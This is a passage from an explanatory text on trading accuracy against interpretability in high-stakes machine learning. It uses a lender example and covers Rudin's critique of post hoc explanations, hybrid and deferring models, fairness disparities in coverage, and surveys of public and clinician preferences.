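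Staff make fewer data-entry mistakes when a model has fewer inputs. COMPAS needs more than 130. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record, compared with 5% for a model with five inputs. Not every error changes a score, and an error is more likely to change the result of a short decision tree than of a model with 130 inputs, but staff can check five answers in a minute.

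Interpretable models are easier to maintain. A team that deploys a black box with an explanation tool has two models to maintain, and when an explanation looks wrong, it has to work out which one is at fault. *Augmenting Decision Competence in Healthcare Using AI-based Cognitive Models* (Keller, Jenny and colleagues, 2020) presents a three-question tree for identifying surgical patients who might need intensive care. The tree fits on a laminated card and needs no computer. However, Rudin concedes that interpretable models often take more analyst time and expertise to build.

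Keller and colleagues gave up a lot of accuracy for their card. The tree had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.98 for logistic regression. They note that this measures statistical performance and not performance in the field, where doctors might use the tree better than a formula. They may be right, but they did not test it. The stakes are high. In a European study they cite, 73% of the patients who died within a week of surgery had never been in intensive care. Logistic regression is also interpretable, so the tree's advantage is that it is easier to use at the bedside. A hospital with working computers might reasonably decide that this does not justify losing 0.07 in AUC.

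The lender should count contestability, upkeep and ease of use when it sets the margin. Its two-point margin is worth £144,000 a year, which has to account for the cost of maintaining and auditing an opaque system and whatever the lender would pay to let applicants contest a refusal. If the lender counted these benefits again after seeing the results, it could excuse almost any gap. A fault in the data is different because it makes the measured gap wrong, so the analyst should correct the data and measure the gap again.

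### Explaining a black box instead

Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, a team should not try to avoid the choice by deploying a black box and adding post hoc explanations. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell which people those are.

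An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how it works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history, which ProPublica's linear model could not fully capture. She would call such accounts "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

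Rudin's argument applies less directly to some methods. SHAP's contributions add up exactly to the model's output for each applicant, so the explanation always matches the score. But it can give a wrong impression of how the score would change if the applicant's savings changed. The lender can find the exact change by altering the savings figure and running the black box again. Rudin objects that knowing how the score would change still doesn't help an officer weigh facts that are missing from the database.

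The argument for interpretable models is most persuasive where one performs as well as a black box. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, points out that the rule of choosing the most interpretable of the best-performing models gives no guidance when black boxes clearly perform better. Rudin's weaker policy proposal fits that case better. It would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are, so that others could judge whether the gain in accuracy was worth the loss of interpretability.

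Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, a study from September 2026, offer evidence for the other side. They reasoned that a good explanation should let someone reconstruct the model's predictions. For SHAP, they averaged the contributions at each value of an input to make one curve per input. They then added up the curves' values for each new case, fitting nothing except the overall level. On eight classification datasets, they tested how well the results predicted the real outcomes:

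| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| GAM fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Built from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Built from partial dependence plots | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Built from ALE plots | 0.870 |

The SHAP explanations conveyed nearly as much about the outcome as the whole GAM did. A team that deployed the black box would therefore gain 0.017 in AUC over the GAM and, by this measure, lose little of the information the GAM would have provided. Selbæk and Hammer think their results count somewhat against Rudin's position but don't settle the debate.

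However, both the SHAP predictor and the GAM are less accurate than the black box. The researchers attribute the gap to interactions between inputs, which a sum of curves cannot show. If the black box refuses an applicant whom the GAM would have accepted, the officer may therefore find nothing in the curves to justify the difference. The GAM had no terms for pairs of inputs, so an explainable boosting machine, which can include them, might have come closer to the black box's accuracy.

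The study had no human participants, so it did not test whether people could understand the explanations. Selbæk and Hammer say that an explanation spread over forty inputs could score well and still be useless in practice. They also say that their measure does not cover auditability, recourse or contestability. None of the datasets concerned lending. Selbæk and Hammer excluded a credit dataset because most of its inputs had only two values, which makes the methods hard to tell apart.

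### When simplicity is unfair

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that simplifying a model makes it less fair as well as less accurate, although people often expect a readable model to be fairer because they can inspect it for bias. In their framework, a simple model, such as a short decision tree, sorts applicants into groups by fixing some inputs and ignoring the others, then gives everyone in a group the group's average score.

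Suppose that 100 of the lender's applicants have low savings and short tenure, and 60 of them would repay. Using the tree, the lender refuses them all. Twenty of the 100 have always paid their rent on time, which the tree does not use, and 18 of those 20 would repay. If most of the 20 belong to a disadvantaged group, putting them in a separate branch and accepting them would make the lender's decisions more accurate and admit more people from that group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that for every simple model that groups together people of different quality, a similar split produces a more complex model that is at least as good on both accuracy and equity whatever share of applicants the lender accepts, and better on both for some shares.

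Their second result is that simplifying a model can create an incentive to discriminate. They imagine a college that simplifies its ranking by ignoring admission essays. Applicants from poorly funded schools are less likely to write strong essays. The college had no use for an applicant's background when it read the essays, but it can now improve its predictions by marking disadvantaged applicants down. Consistent with this, a field experiment by Agan and Starr found that racial disparities in callbacks grew after some US jurisdictions barred employers from asking job applicants about criminal records.

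The theorem compares a simple model with the best use of complete and accurate information, but the lender's forest learns from limited data, so the theorem does not show that the forest is fairer than the tree. A forest trained on the same four inputs as the tree also leaves out rent payments. The theorem assumes that otherwise identical applicants have the same true quality whatever their group. It covers only simplification by grouping, so it doesn't directly apply to a GAM that uses every input. The lender should count wrongful refusals by group for both models, and be suspicious of a simple model that saves a question by dropping the one input on which disadvantaged applicants could show their strengths.

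*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) used US credit data to simulate a lender and its regulator. The lender trained an ensemble of trees on more than 500 inputs from over 200,000 borrowers, and the regulator could see only a short linear summary of the model. Without regulation, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority ones. Requiring the lender to use a linear regression on a few inputs reduced this difference by only 1.0 point and made the predictions considerably worse. The regulator did better by allowing the complex model and restricting what its summary could look like. The difference fell to 0.9 points with a general-purpose summary, and almost to zero with one designed to detect disparities between groups.

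This is good evidence that a regulator can control a black box without inspecting all of it. It is weaker evidence against interpretable models, because the only one tested was a regression on a few inputs, and a good GAM might have done much better. The summaries also served the regulator, and an applicant could not learn from them why the lender had refused her.

### A decision rule

The lender can now combine the measured gap with its margin of two points. The intervals in the table are invented examples.

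| What the lender finds | Example: 95% interval for the gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The whole interval is below the margin. | 0.4 to 1.6 points | **Keep the simple model.** |
| The interval includes the margin, or nobody has yet tried to close the gap. | 0.2 to 2.2 points | **Improve further.** Test on more loans, add inputs or try another kind of simple model, with a deadline and a fixed number of tests. |
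| The whole interval is above the margin, and most of the gain comes from cases that the lender can identify beforehand. | 2.4 to 4.0 points | **Escalate those cases** and leave the rest to the simple model. |
| The whole interval is above the margin, and the gain is spread across all kinds of case. | 2.4 to 4.0 points | **Escalate all cases.** |

If the deadline passes while the interval still includes the margin, the approvers should go by the best estimate, keeping the simple model if it is below two points and escalating if it is above. This rule favors neither model. A hospital that worries more about missed cases, or a court that worries more about unexplained decisions, could choose a different default, as long as it does so in advance.

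Before switching to the more complex model, the lender also has to meet the other conditions in its record, including tested explanations and accurate reasons for refusal. If it can't, it keeps the simple model and records how much that costs each year, so that the approvers know what better explanations would be worth. It should also compare the two models' errors for each group of applicants, since the complex model can be more accurate on average but less accurate for some groups.

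### When to reopen the choice

The lender should write down which events will trigger a new comparison:

- **The costs change.** If a missed default rises from £1,800 to £3,000, the analyst has to reset the cut-offs and the approvers have to reconsider the margin.
- **The applicants change.** A new product or a recession can alter the default rate and the patterns that predict default.
- **Someone finds a fault in the data.** The earlier gap may then have been partly an illusion.
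- **The law changes**, for example when the UK's statutory code appears.
- **Explanations fail an audit.** If the reasons given for refusals turn out not to be the real ones, the lender no longer meets its own conditions for using a black box.
- **A better simple model becomes available.** The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s had no GAM that could match a neural network. A lender that escalated in 2026 may find that a readable model has caught up by 2028.
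- **The black box's lead shrinks in use.** The lender should go back to the simple model if the whole interval for the gap falls below the margin.

The lender can go back to the simple model only if it has kept that model up to date. The analyst should refit the simple model whenever she refits the black box, and record its recommendation on every application without showing it to the officers. The comparison will still favour the black box in one respect, because the lender will learn the outcomes only of loans that the black box approved. To test the simple model fairly, the lender could grant a small random sample of the loans that only the simple model would have approved. It should budget for the cost of this before adopting the black box.

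## Sending only the difficult cases to the black box

Most of the lead that the lender's challenger has over the tree may come from one kind of applicant, such as people with short tenure and low savings. In that case the lender can use a hybrid model, which sends only those applicants to the black box and uses the tree for the rest. A hybrid's *coverage* is the share of cases handled by its interpretable part.

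Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, reproduce a small hybrid that Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji trained on the COMPAS data. It predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years:

1. No prior crimes and aged 30 or over: predict no.
2. More than five prior crimes and aged 24 to 30: predict yes.
3. One to three prior crimes and aged 30 or over: predict no.
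4. Anyone else: use the random forest.

A defendant who meets one of the first three rules gets a prediction that anyone can check. The others get the forest's output.

### What coverage costs

If $C$ is the coverage, $a_s$ is the simple part's accuracy on the cases it decides and $a_b$ is the black box's accuracy on the rest, then

$$\text{accuracy of the hybrid} = C\,a_s + (1-C)\,a_b.$$

Suppose a lender uses a decision tree to decide 70% of applications with 95% accuracy, and a black box to decide the others with 80% accuracy. The hybrid's accuracy is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 80, or 90.5%. If the black box would be 96% accurate on the tree's cases, using it for every application would give 0.7 × 96 + 0.3 × 80, or 91.2%. The lender gives up 0.7 percentage points of accuracy to have 70% of its decisions made by a model it can interpret.

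The 80% appears in both sums and cancels out. The accuracy lost by using a hybrid instead of the black box is therefore the coverage multiplied by the black box's lead on the covered cases, here 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points. If the simple model is more accurate on those cases, the hybrid is more accurate overall than the black box.

Plotting the best accuracy available at each level of coverage gives the *accuracy–coverage frontier*. Suppose the tree in the example consists of three rules, which the lender can adopt one at a time:

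| Rules in use | Coverage | Black box's lead on the newly covered cases | Accuracy of the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 91.2% |
| First | 30% | 0 points | 91.2% |
| First two | 50% | 0.5 points | 91.1% |
| All three | 70% | 3 points | 90.5% |

The third rule accounts for 0.6 of the 0.7 points. A lender that looked only at the average lead of one point would miss this and might prefer to stop at 50%.

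The formula can mislead when one outcome is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants would default, and the simple part handles 700 applicants, granting loans to 675 repayers and 25 defaulters. Its coverage is 70% and its accuracy is 96.4%, but it catches no defaulters. Even with a perfect black box, the hybrid's sensitivity could then be only 75%. Because the lender measures balanced accuracy, it should apply the formula separately to defaulters and repayers, using each group's own coverage.

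### Rules and scores that leave some cases undecided

Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hybrid Predictive Models*, train the interpretable part around a black box that already exists. They need only its predictions on the training data, so a lender could do this with a bought model whose workings the vendor keeps secret. Their first design has one set of rules for "yes" and one for "no", and a case that meets no rule goes to the black box. The training program minimises

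$$\text{error} + \alpha_1 \cdot (\text{number of conditions}) - \alpha_2 \cdot (\text{coverage}).$$

With $\alpha_1 = 0.001$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.05$, each condition counts as much as 0.1 percentage points of error, and covering another 10% of cases offsets 0.5 points. So a new rule with two conditions that covers another 10% of cases is worth adding if it raises the error by less than 0.3 points. The program starts with no rules. At each step it tries removing a rule, adding one, or changing the rules to correct a particular mistake. Early in the search, it sometimes accepts a worse set of rules to avoid getting stuck.

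On census data, the program found two rules that covered 71.6% of people. One applies to people with no capital gains or losses, at most 13 years of education, no bachelor's degree and a job outside technical support. The hybrid was 85.0% accurate, compared with 85.6% for the black box alone, so the rules were about 0.8 percentage points less accurate than the black box on the people they covered.

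Both rules predict an income below $50,000, so the black box made every prediction of a higher income. A lender could easily end up with a similar split, in which the rules approve the obvious good risks and the black box makes every refusal. The rules' coverage would look excellent, but the refused applicants, who are owed reasons, would all have opaque decisions.

Wang and Lin's second design uses a weighted sum of the inputs with two cut-offs. A score above the upper one means yes, a score below the lower one means no, and cases in between go to the black box. Training penalises the distance between the cut-offs, since a narrower gap means higher coverage. *Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors* (Rafique, Wang and Lin, 2019) extends this to more than two outcomes. A separate linear model scores the case for each outcome. The outcome with the highest score is chosen only if that score exceeds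 all the others by a set margin, and otherwise the case goes to the black box. For a given set of penalties, the training problem is convex, so the program can find the best solution without getting stuck at a worse one.

Rafique and colleagues tested this on an Indian health survey, predicting which of five categories, four illness types or no illness, applied to a child under five. A random forest was 66.0% accurate. The hybrid was 66.4% accurate with a coverage of 77.7%, and its five linear models had only 26 non-zero weights in total. Ordinary decision trees were 62% to 63% accurate with 46 to 84 rules. But on the other three datasets, higher coverage reduced accuracy from the start.

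Wang and Lin's results varied just as much between datasets. Accuracy on the census data hardly changed until coverage reached about 50%. On data from a survey of young people exposed to violence, accuracy rose slightly until coverage reached 80%, then dropped quickly. It fell steadily as coverage rose when the task was to predict who would accept a coupon or whom New York police would frisk.

A hybrid can also be worse than a fully interpretable model. Wang and Lin built several hybrids, with at most 25 conditions each, to predict cardiovascular disease in 12,907 patients. An interpretable linear model with 19 weights had a higher AUC than two of them. Those two would make sense only for someone who can follow rules but finds a sum of 19 terms too hard. The lender should therefore include its best simple model in the comparison, as the point on the frontier with 100% coverage.

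### Choosing coverage after training

With the designs above, the analyst must retrain to change the coverage. *Companion rule lists*, introduced by Pan, Wang and Hara in 2020, give the user more choice. The rules come in a fixed order, and the user can rely on the first few and leave the remaining cases to the black box, as in the three-rule example. Training aims for good accuracy across the whole range of coverage, not just at one level. Pan, Wang and Hara also asked people how they would balance coverage against accuracy. According to Wang and Lin, the answers varied greatly with the task and the models, which is a reason to offer several levels of coverage.

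Pisztora and Li (2024), in *Learning Performance Maximizing Ensembles with Explainability Guarantees*, allow any coverage at all. They train an interpretable model and a black box separately on all the data, and then rank the training cases by how suitable they are for the interpretable model:

1. Cases that only the interpretable model gets right.
2. Cases that both get right.
3. Cases that both get wrong.
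4. Cases that only the black box gets right.

Within each group, a case ranks higher if the interpretable model does well on it relative to the black box. Nobody knows which model is right about a new case, so a third model, the allocator, learns to predict the ranking. At 60% coverage, the interpretable model handles the top 60% of cases. Raising coverage to 70% adds cases without moving any of the earlier ones to the black box.

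Across 31 datasets, the combination did at least as well as the better of its two models at 74% of coverage levels on average. But the allocator captured only 37% of the improvement that perfect allocation would have achieved over random allocation. At about two-thirds of coverage levels, Pisztora and Li got better validation results from a much simpler method, which sends a case to the interpretable model when the two models' predictions are close.

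That simpler method makes coverage less valuable to the lender. If the tree decides a case only when the black box agrees, every verdict is the one the black box would have given. The tree supplies a reason, but an applicant could meet its conditions for approval and still be refused because her case went to the black box when the two models disagreed. A fixed cut-off on the ranking also gives the intended coverage only while new applicants resemble the old ones. Taking the top 60% of each week's applications would keep the share constant, but whether the tree or the black box decided an application would then depend on who else applied that week.

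### Multistage Defer Trees

The newest design keeps the routing readable. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, including Rudin, 2026) uses a sequence of sparse trees. Each endpoint either gives a verdict or defers the case to the next tree, and cases that the last tree defers go to a black box. If the first tree decides 750 of 1,000 applications, the second 100 and the third 50, the black box gets the remaining 100 and the coverage is 90%.

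Each tree is chosen to minimize the usual sparse-tree objective, the number of errors plus a penalty $\tau$ per question, with an added penalty $\eta$ per deferred case. Suppose 100 applicants reach an endpoint where the tree's best prediction is wrong for 20 of them and the black box is wrong for 12. With $\eta = 0.05$, deferring adds 12 + 5 = 17 to the objective, compared with 20 for the tree's own prediction, so the tree defers. With $\eta = 0.1$, deferring adds 22, so the tree uses its own prediction.

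Training alternates between the two kinds of model:

1. Fit the black box to all the cases.
2. Fit a tree that can defer to it.
3. Reduce the weight of the cases that the tree decided, especially those least like the deferred ones.
4. Refit the black box with the new weights, and fit another tree for the cases still undecided.
5. Repeat until no cases remain, the number stops falling or the sequence reaches its maximum length, which was six trees in the experiments. Then refit the black box once more if it still has cases to decide.

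The third step guards against overfitting. A black box looks best on training data where it has memorised accidents, so a tree tends to defer those cases, and the apparent advantage disappears on new ones. Training later models on the deferred cases alone would make this worse. Heile and colleagues instead give every decided case a weight of

$$(1-\mu)(1+\text{distance})^{-\gamma},$$

where the distance is how far its inputs would have to change for the trees to defer it. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 2$, a case at a distance of 1 counts an eighth as much as a deferred case.

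Growing the first tree is not equivalent to adding a second. Heile and colleagues prove that if a tree is already optimal and one of its endpoints defers $n$ cases, any subtree that copied the black box's verdicts there would need at least $1 + \eta n/\tau$ endpoints. With 200 cases, $\eta = 0.05$ and $\tau = 1$, the minimum is 11 endpoints. A second tree can add less complexity because it serves all the deferring endpoints at once, so each new question is added only once.

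The finished models can be short. One that predicts demand for bicycle hire has two trees with 13 endpoints in total. Another, which detects fraudulent websites, has nine rules, with five in the first stage and two each in the second and third.

Heile and colleagues tested the method on 25 datasets. The table shows eight of them, with the black box (XGBoost) limited to a quarter of the test cases.

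| Dataset | Decided by the trees | One tree alone | Random forest | Multistage trees with XGBoost | XGBoost alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 93% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| Home equity loans | 94% | 70.5% | 70.8% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| COMPAS | 88% | 67.3% | 67.4% | 66.9% | 67.6% |
| Customers leaving | 95% | 94.2% | 95.1% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Bicycle hire | 85% | 93.5% | 94.3% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
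| House prices | 79% | 88.9% | 90.2% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Fraudulent websites | 81% | 95.3% | 97.2% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Wine quality | 80% | 83.4% | 88.5% | 87.9% | 88.6% |

Where XGBoost clearly outperformed a single tree, the hybrid closed most of the gap. When predicting which customers would leave a company, it did so while sending only one case in 20 to XGBoost. Its largest shortfall on any dataset was 3.1 points. When allowed to send about 40% of cases to XGBoost, the hybrid came within 2% of XGBoost's accuracy on all 25 datasets. None of the other hybrids tested could do this without sending most cases to XGBoost.

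On the two lending datasets, however, the hybrid could gain almost no accuracy, because XGBoost beat a single tree by only 0.1 points on credit cards and 0.6 on home equity loans. The hybrid sent 6% or 7% of cases to a black box for no real benefit. Balanced accuracy might show a larger gap than these plain accuracies do, but a lender with results like these should keep the tree.

The last model does not have to be opaque either. Heile and colleagues also tried ending the sequence with an ordinary tree, which makes the whole system interpretable, and usually got better results than with a single near-optimal tree. With an explainable boosting machine in last place, results came close to XGBoost's on some datasets but fell well short on the bicycle hire and fraudulent website datasets. Wang and Lin suggest that a person could replace the black box, and a lender might well prefer to give a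 few hundred hard cases a year to an experienced officer. The team should try these alternatives before accepting a black box for even a tenth of its cases.

### Who gets the opaque decision

In a hybrid, the people with the hardest cases get opaque decisions, which are also the most likely to be wrong. With a single deferring tree, Heile and colleagues found an error rate of 0.7% on the websites the tree decided and 11.8% on those it deferred. For home equity loans, the rates were 26% and 36%. Applicants whose cases are deferred therefore have more reason to contest the decision, but are less able to see how the lender reached it.

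A reliabilist would reply that people whose cases go to the black box benefit from it, because a well-trained hybrid sends it only the cases where it makes fewer mistakes than the tree. This is a fair reason to prefer the hybrid to using the tree for everyone, but it is less convincing to an applicant with unusual circumstances, who may be best protected by an officer who notices what is missing from the data.

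Some groups have more hard cases than others. In the COMPAS hybrid at the start of this section, all three rules require an age of at least 24, so every younger defendant goes to the random forest. Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure this disparity as the difference between the highest and lowest group coverage. If a lender's tree decides 85% of applications from homeowners and 55% from tenants, the disparity is 30 percentage points.

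One study trained four kinds of hybrid, including Wang and Lin's rule sets and companion rule lists, on the COMPAS data and two census datasets. It refitted each one 1,000 times on resampled data at each of ten settings, and kept the models that were nearly as accurate as the best. Coverage, the share of cases decided by the rules, differed substantially by age, sex or race almost everywhere. In several cases the gap approached 100 percentage points, with one group nearly always getting the rules and another nearly always getting the black box. With Wang and Lin's rule sets on the COMPAS data, African-American defendants generally had the lowest coverage of the three racial groups. Disparities were usually largest when overall coverage was between 25% and 75%. They have to shrink as coverage nears 0% or 100%, where everyone gets the same treatment.

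Routing can also be arbitrary for an individual. If $f$ is the share of similarly accurate hybrids in which the rules decide a person's case, Jabbar Zare and colleagues define arbitrariness as

$$1 - 2\left|f - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

A person covered by the rules in 90 of 100 models scores 0.2, and a person covered in 50 scores 1. Whether someone with a high score gets a readable decision or an opaque one depends on which of several equally good models the analyst happened to fit. High scores were again most common at moderate coverage.

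Jabbar Zare and colleagues reduced the group disparities by changing two of the training programs to reject any set of rules with a disparity above five points. On new COMPAS cases, disparities fell sharply while accuracy and the number of rules barely changed. Differences between groups in the predictions often fell too, but the change did not reduce individual arbitrariness. A program can also meet a disparity limit by levelling down, that is, by sending more of the better-covered group to the black box, so the lender should set a minimum coverage for each group as well.

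### Whether people can follow the routing

An applicant who asks why the lender refused her may also need to know why the black box handled her case. With rule lists and deferring trees, the officer can point to the conditions she met or failed to meet. Pisztora and Li's allocators, however, are themselves ensembles of trees or neural networks. A lender using one could give her a readable reason for the refusal but not for the choice of model, even though both steps are part of the method applied to her case.

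Routing also makes it harder to tell refused applicants what to change. Suppose the tree refuses an applicant with short tenure and £1,500 in savings, and its rule implies that £2,000 would be enough. If people with short tenure and £2,000 in savings go to the black box, she could save the extra £500 and still be refused. The lender should test such advice by running the altered application through the whole hybrid.

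### Setting and monitoring coverage

Some programs, including the ones that Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji developed, accept a minimum coverage directly. With Multistage Defer Trees the analyst controls it through the price of deferral, and small changes in that price can have large effects. These are Heile and colleagues' results for customers leaving a company, with the price of a question held constant:

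| Price of a deferral | Sent to the black box | Accuracy | Endpoints in the trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 95.7% | 2 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 95.6% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 95.8% | 17 |
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 94.3% | 26 |

The analyst should try many penalties, because with only the first and last she would conclude that she had to choose between a black box and a tree that was 1.4 points worse. She should plot the frontier by cross-validation and pick the highest coverage at which the hybrid's loss relative to the black box stays safely within the margin. The lender then tests only that hybrid on new loans. It should also set minimum coverage for refusals and for each group of applicants, and check that an officer can still follow the longest path through the trees in two minutes.

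Coverage chosen in this way should hold for similar applicants. In Heile and colleagues' experiments, the share of cases reaching the black box differed between training and test data by an average of at most about 1.5 percentage points on any dataset. But those experiments split the data randomly, and a lender's applicants change over time. Suppose a lender's trees decide 80% of its 20,000 applications a year, mostly from people with long job tenure. If a recession moves many applicants into new jobs and coverage falls to 65%, the black box will decide 7,000 applications a year instead of 4,000, even though nobody has changed the model or approved using it more widely.

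The lender can detect this quickly because measuring coverage, unlike measuring accuracy, doesn't require waiting to see who defaults. With about 1,670 applications a month and a normal coverage of 80%, chance alone gives a standard error of about one point, so a month below 77% warrants investigation. The analyst should always compare coverage with the level the approvers accepted. If the analyst compared each month only with the one before, coverage could fall by a point a month for a year without triggering an investigation.

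Stable coverage can still hide a problem, so the lender needs to track more than the total:

| What to track | When it is known | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases decided at each endpoint | Same day | Applicants have changed, even if total coverage has not |
| Coverage by group and among refusals | Monthly | Some people are losing access to readable decisions |
| How often the black box would have disagreed with the trees | Same day | One of the two may no longer fit the applicants |
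| Error rate of each part | When loans mature | The trees, the black box or the division between them needs refitting |

The approvers should also limit the share of cases that the black box may decide. If more cases than that would go to the black box, loan officers can take the extra ones while the analyst refits the trees.

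## What people say they prefer: accuracy or interpretability

The lender's managers set its two-point margin without asking applicants or loan officers, who might have chosen a different figure. In studies mostly about medicine, researchers have asked the public, patients and doctors how they would trade accuracy against interpretability. The answers conflict sharply, with respectable studies supporting each side.

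### Two citizens' juries

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two juries of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, that met in February 2019. Each jury spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes them less accurate. The jurors broadly matched the English population in age, sex and education. They heard from experts, including one who argued for accuracy and one who argued for explanations. They then considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution.

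For each use, the jurors voted for one of three imaginary systems. The accuracy figures come from *Project explAIn* (2019), an interim report by the ICO, the regulator that helped commission the juries.

| System | Accuracy | Explanation | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system | 75% | Full | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Random forest | 85% | Partial | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
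| Deep learning | 95% | None | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

A full explanation let someone trace the system's reasoning from start to finish, while a partial one showed which inputs mattered but not how. Large majorities favored the opaque system in medicine, even though 23 of the 36 jurors had said before the juries met that they were uncomfortable with automated systems making more decisions without human involvement.

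In the medical scenarios, jurors thought that an accurate answer could save a life and that an explanation could wait. Some noted that stroke patients rarely ask how the doctor reached the diagnosis. One compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. In the other two scenarios, jurors wanted explanations so that rejected applicants could improve, offenders would know what to work on, and both could challenge decisions based on biased data. Jurors also cared less about accuracy in recruitment, because they doubted that a job has a single best candidate.

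Every scenario had dissenters. One juror worried that doctors would follow an unexplained system even when it was wrong, and others asked who would be responsible for a fatal misdiagnosis. In the criminal justice scenario, one juror argued that the opaque system would remove the bias of individual police officers.

The juries had some influence on policy. Jurors said medical explanations were less useful because the data were scientific and patients couldn't change them. The ICO listed both points among the factors that affect how much an explanation matters. Its later guidance, which van der Veer and colleagues say drew on the juries, is more willing to accept black boxes for biological and physical data than for social data, a distinction that may partly reflect the views of the 36 jurors.

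The witnesses may partly explain the contrast between medicine and the other scenarios. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a support worker from a stroke charity and a patient waiting for a kidney. In the others, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them. The ICO also acknowledges that the questions may have led jurors to think about the majority who would receive correct decisions. Some practitioners it consulted doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so easily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed.

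The accuracy gap was also large, at 20 percentage points. Among 1,000 stroke patients, the expert system would be wrong for 250 and the deep learning system for 50. The lender's challenger leads its simple model by only 1.2 points, and the votes don't show what jurors would have chosen with a gap that small.

### Surveys that rank explanation above performance

In a *conjoint survey*, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much each feature matters to them. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 Danish adults to make 12 such choices each. Every choice was between three AI systems that a hospital might use to diagnose or treat them, and respondents could also pick none.

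| Feature | Preferred level | Least preferred level | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The doctor is responsible | The system is responsible | 46.8% |
| Explanation | As good as a doctor's | None | 27.3% |
| Discrimination | Tested for bias | Not tested | 14.8% |
| Performance | Significantly better than a doctor | As good as a doctor | 6.6% |
| Type of decision | Diagnosis | Treatment planning | 3.0% |
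| Severity of disease | Less severe only | All | 1.5% |

Respondents gave explanation four times as much weight as performance. Younger, better-educated and urban respondents cared somewhat more about performance, but the differences were too small to change the ranking.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) reports that Haggenmüller and colleagues found a similar order among dermatology patients. Explainability had 26.6% of the weight and diagnostic accuracy had 20.6%. The difference was larger among patients who had already used AI, at 29.5% against 16.0%. About 42% of patients said they would not rely on a system whose decisions neither they nor their doctor could trace.

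Experts in aircraft turbine maintenance had the opposite priorities. In a survey by Wanner and colleagues, which Ploug and colleagues cite, these experts gave performance 61% of the weight, explainability 20%, and the effort of setting up the system 19%.

### Rating interpretability and giving it up

The same public can favour interpretability in one survey and accuracy in another. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and the UK. The researchers first asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how important it was that an AI be explainable "even if it performs accurately". Across 20 uses of AI, average ratings in representative samples were 3.70 in the US and 3.68 in the UK. In an earlier US sample, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for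 organising photographs.

In another study, 261 people rated how important interpretability was for AI systems with stated accuracies from 60% to 90%. The ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but the average was at least 3.72 at every level. Respondents did not have to give anything up, because they rated each system separately.

In two further studies, respondents moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, both groups modestly favoured accuracy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The slider's endpoints encouraged this preference, since an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well someone can explain it. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive.

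Benda and colleagues also combined the two features, but found little enthusiasm for opaque systems. According to Hekler and Buettner, 57.8% of participants were uncomfortable with an unexplainable medical AI that was more than 98% accurate, and 76.6% with one that was 90% accurate. Hekler and Buettner take this as evidence that patients put explanation ahead of accuracy. But accuracy mattered too, since the share of uncomfortable participants rose by about 19 percentage points when accuracy fell by about eight. Some of the discomfort may have been with AI in general. In a Pew survey of 11,004 US adults, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own healthcare provider relied on AI.

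### What doctors say

Doctors also give different answers depending on whether they would have to give up accuracy. In a survey of 170 physicians by Diprose and colleagues, which van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% preferred explainable AI to unexplainable AI, but they were not asked to accept lower accuracy for it.

In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 UK clinicians about software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Most distrusted their current software, and one called it "wildly inaccurate". Several had learned early in their careers to ignore its readings. But they were hopeful about future AI, and most said they would not need to know how it reached a decision if high accuracy was guaranteed.

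Doctors in emergency care said they had no time to study a computer's reasoning. Others pointed out that the current software doesn't explain its results either, and that experienced doctors rely partly on instinct. A few wanted explanations so that they could learn the system's weaknesses or reassure patients by showing that they understood it.

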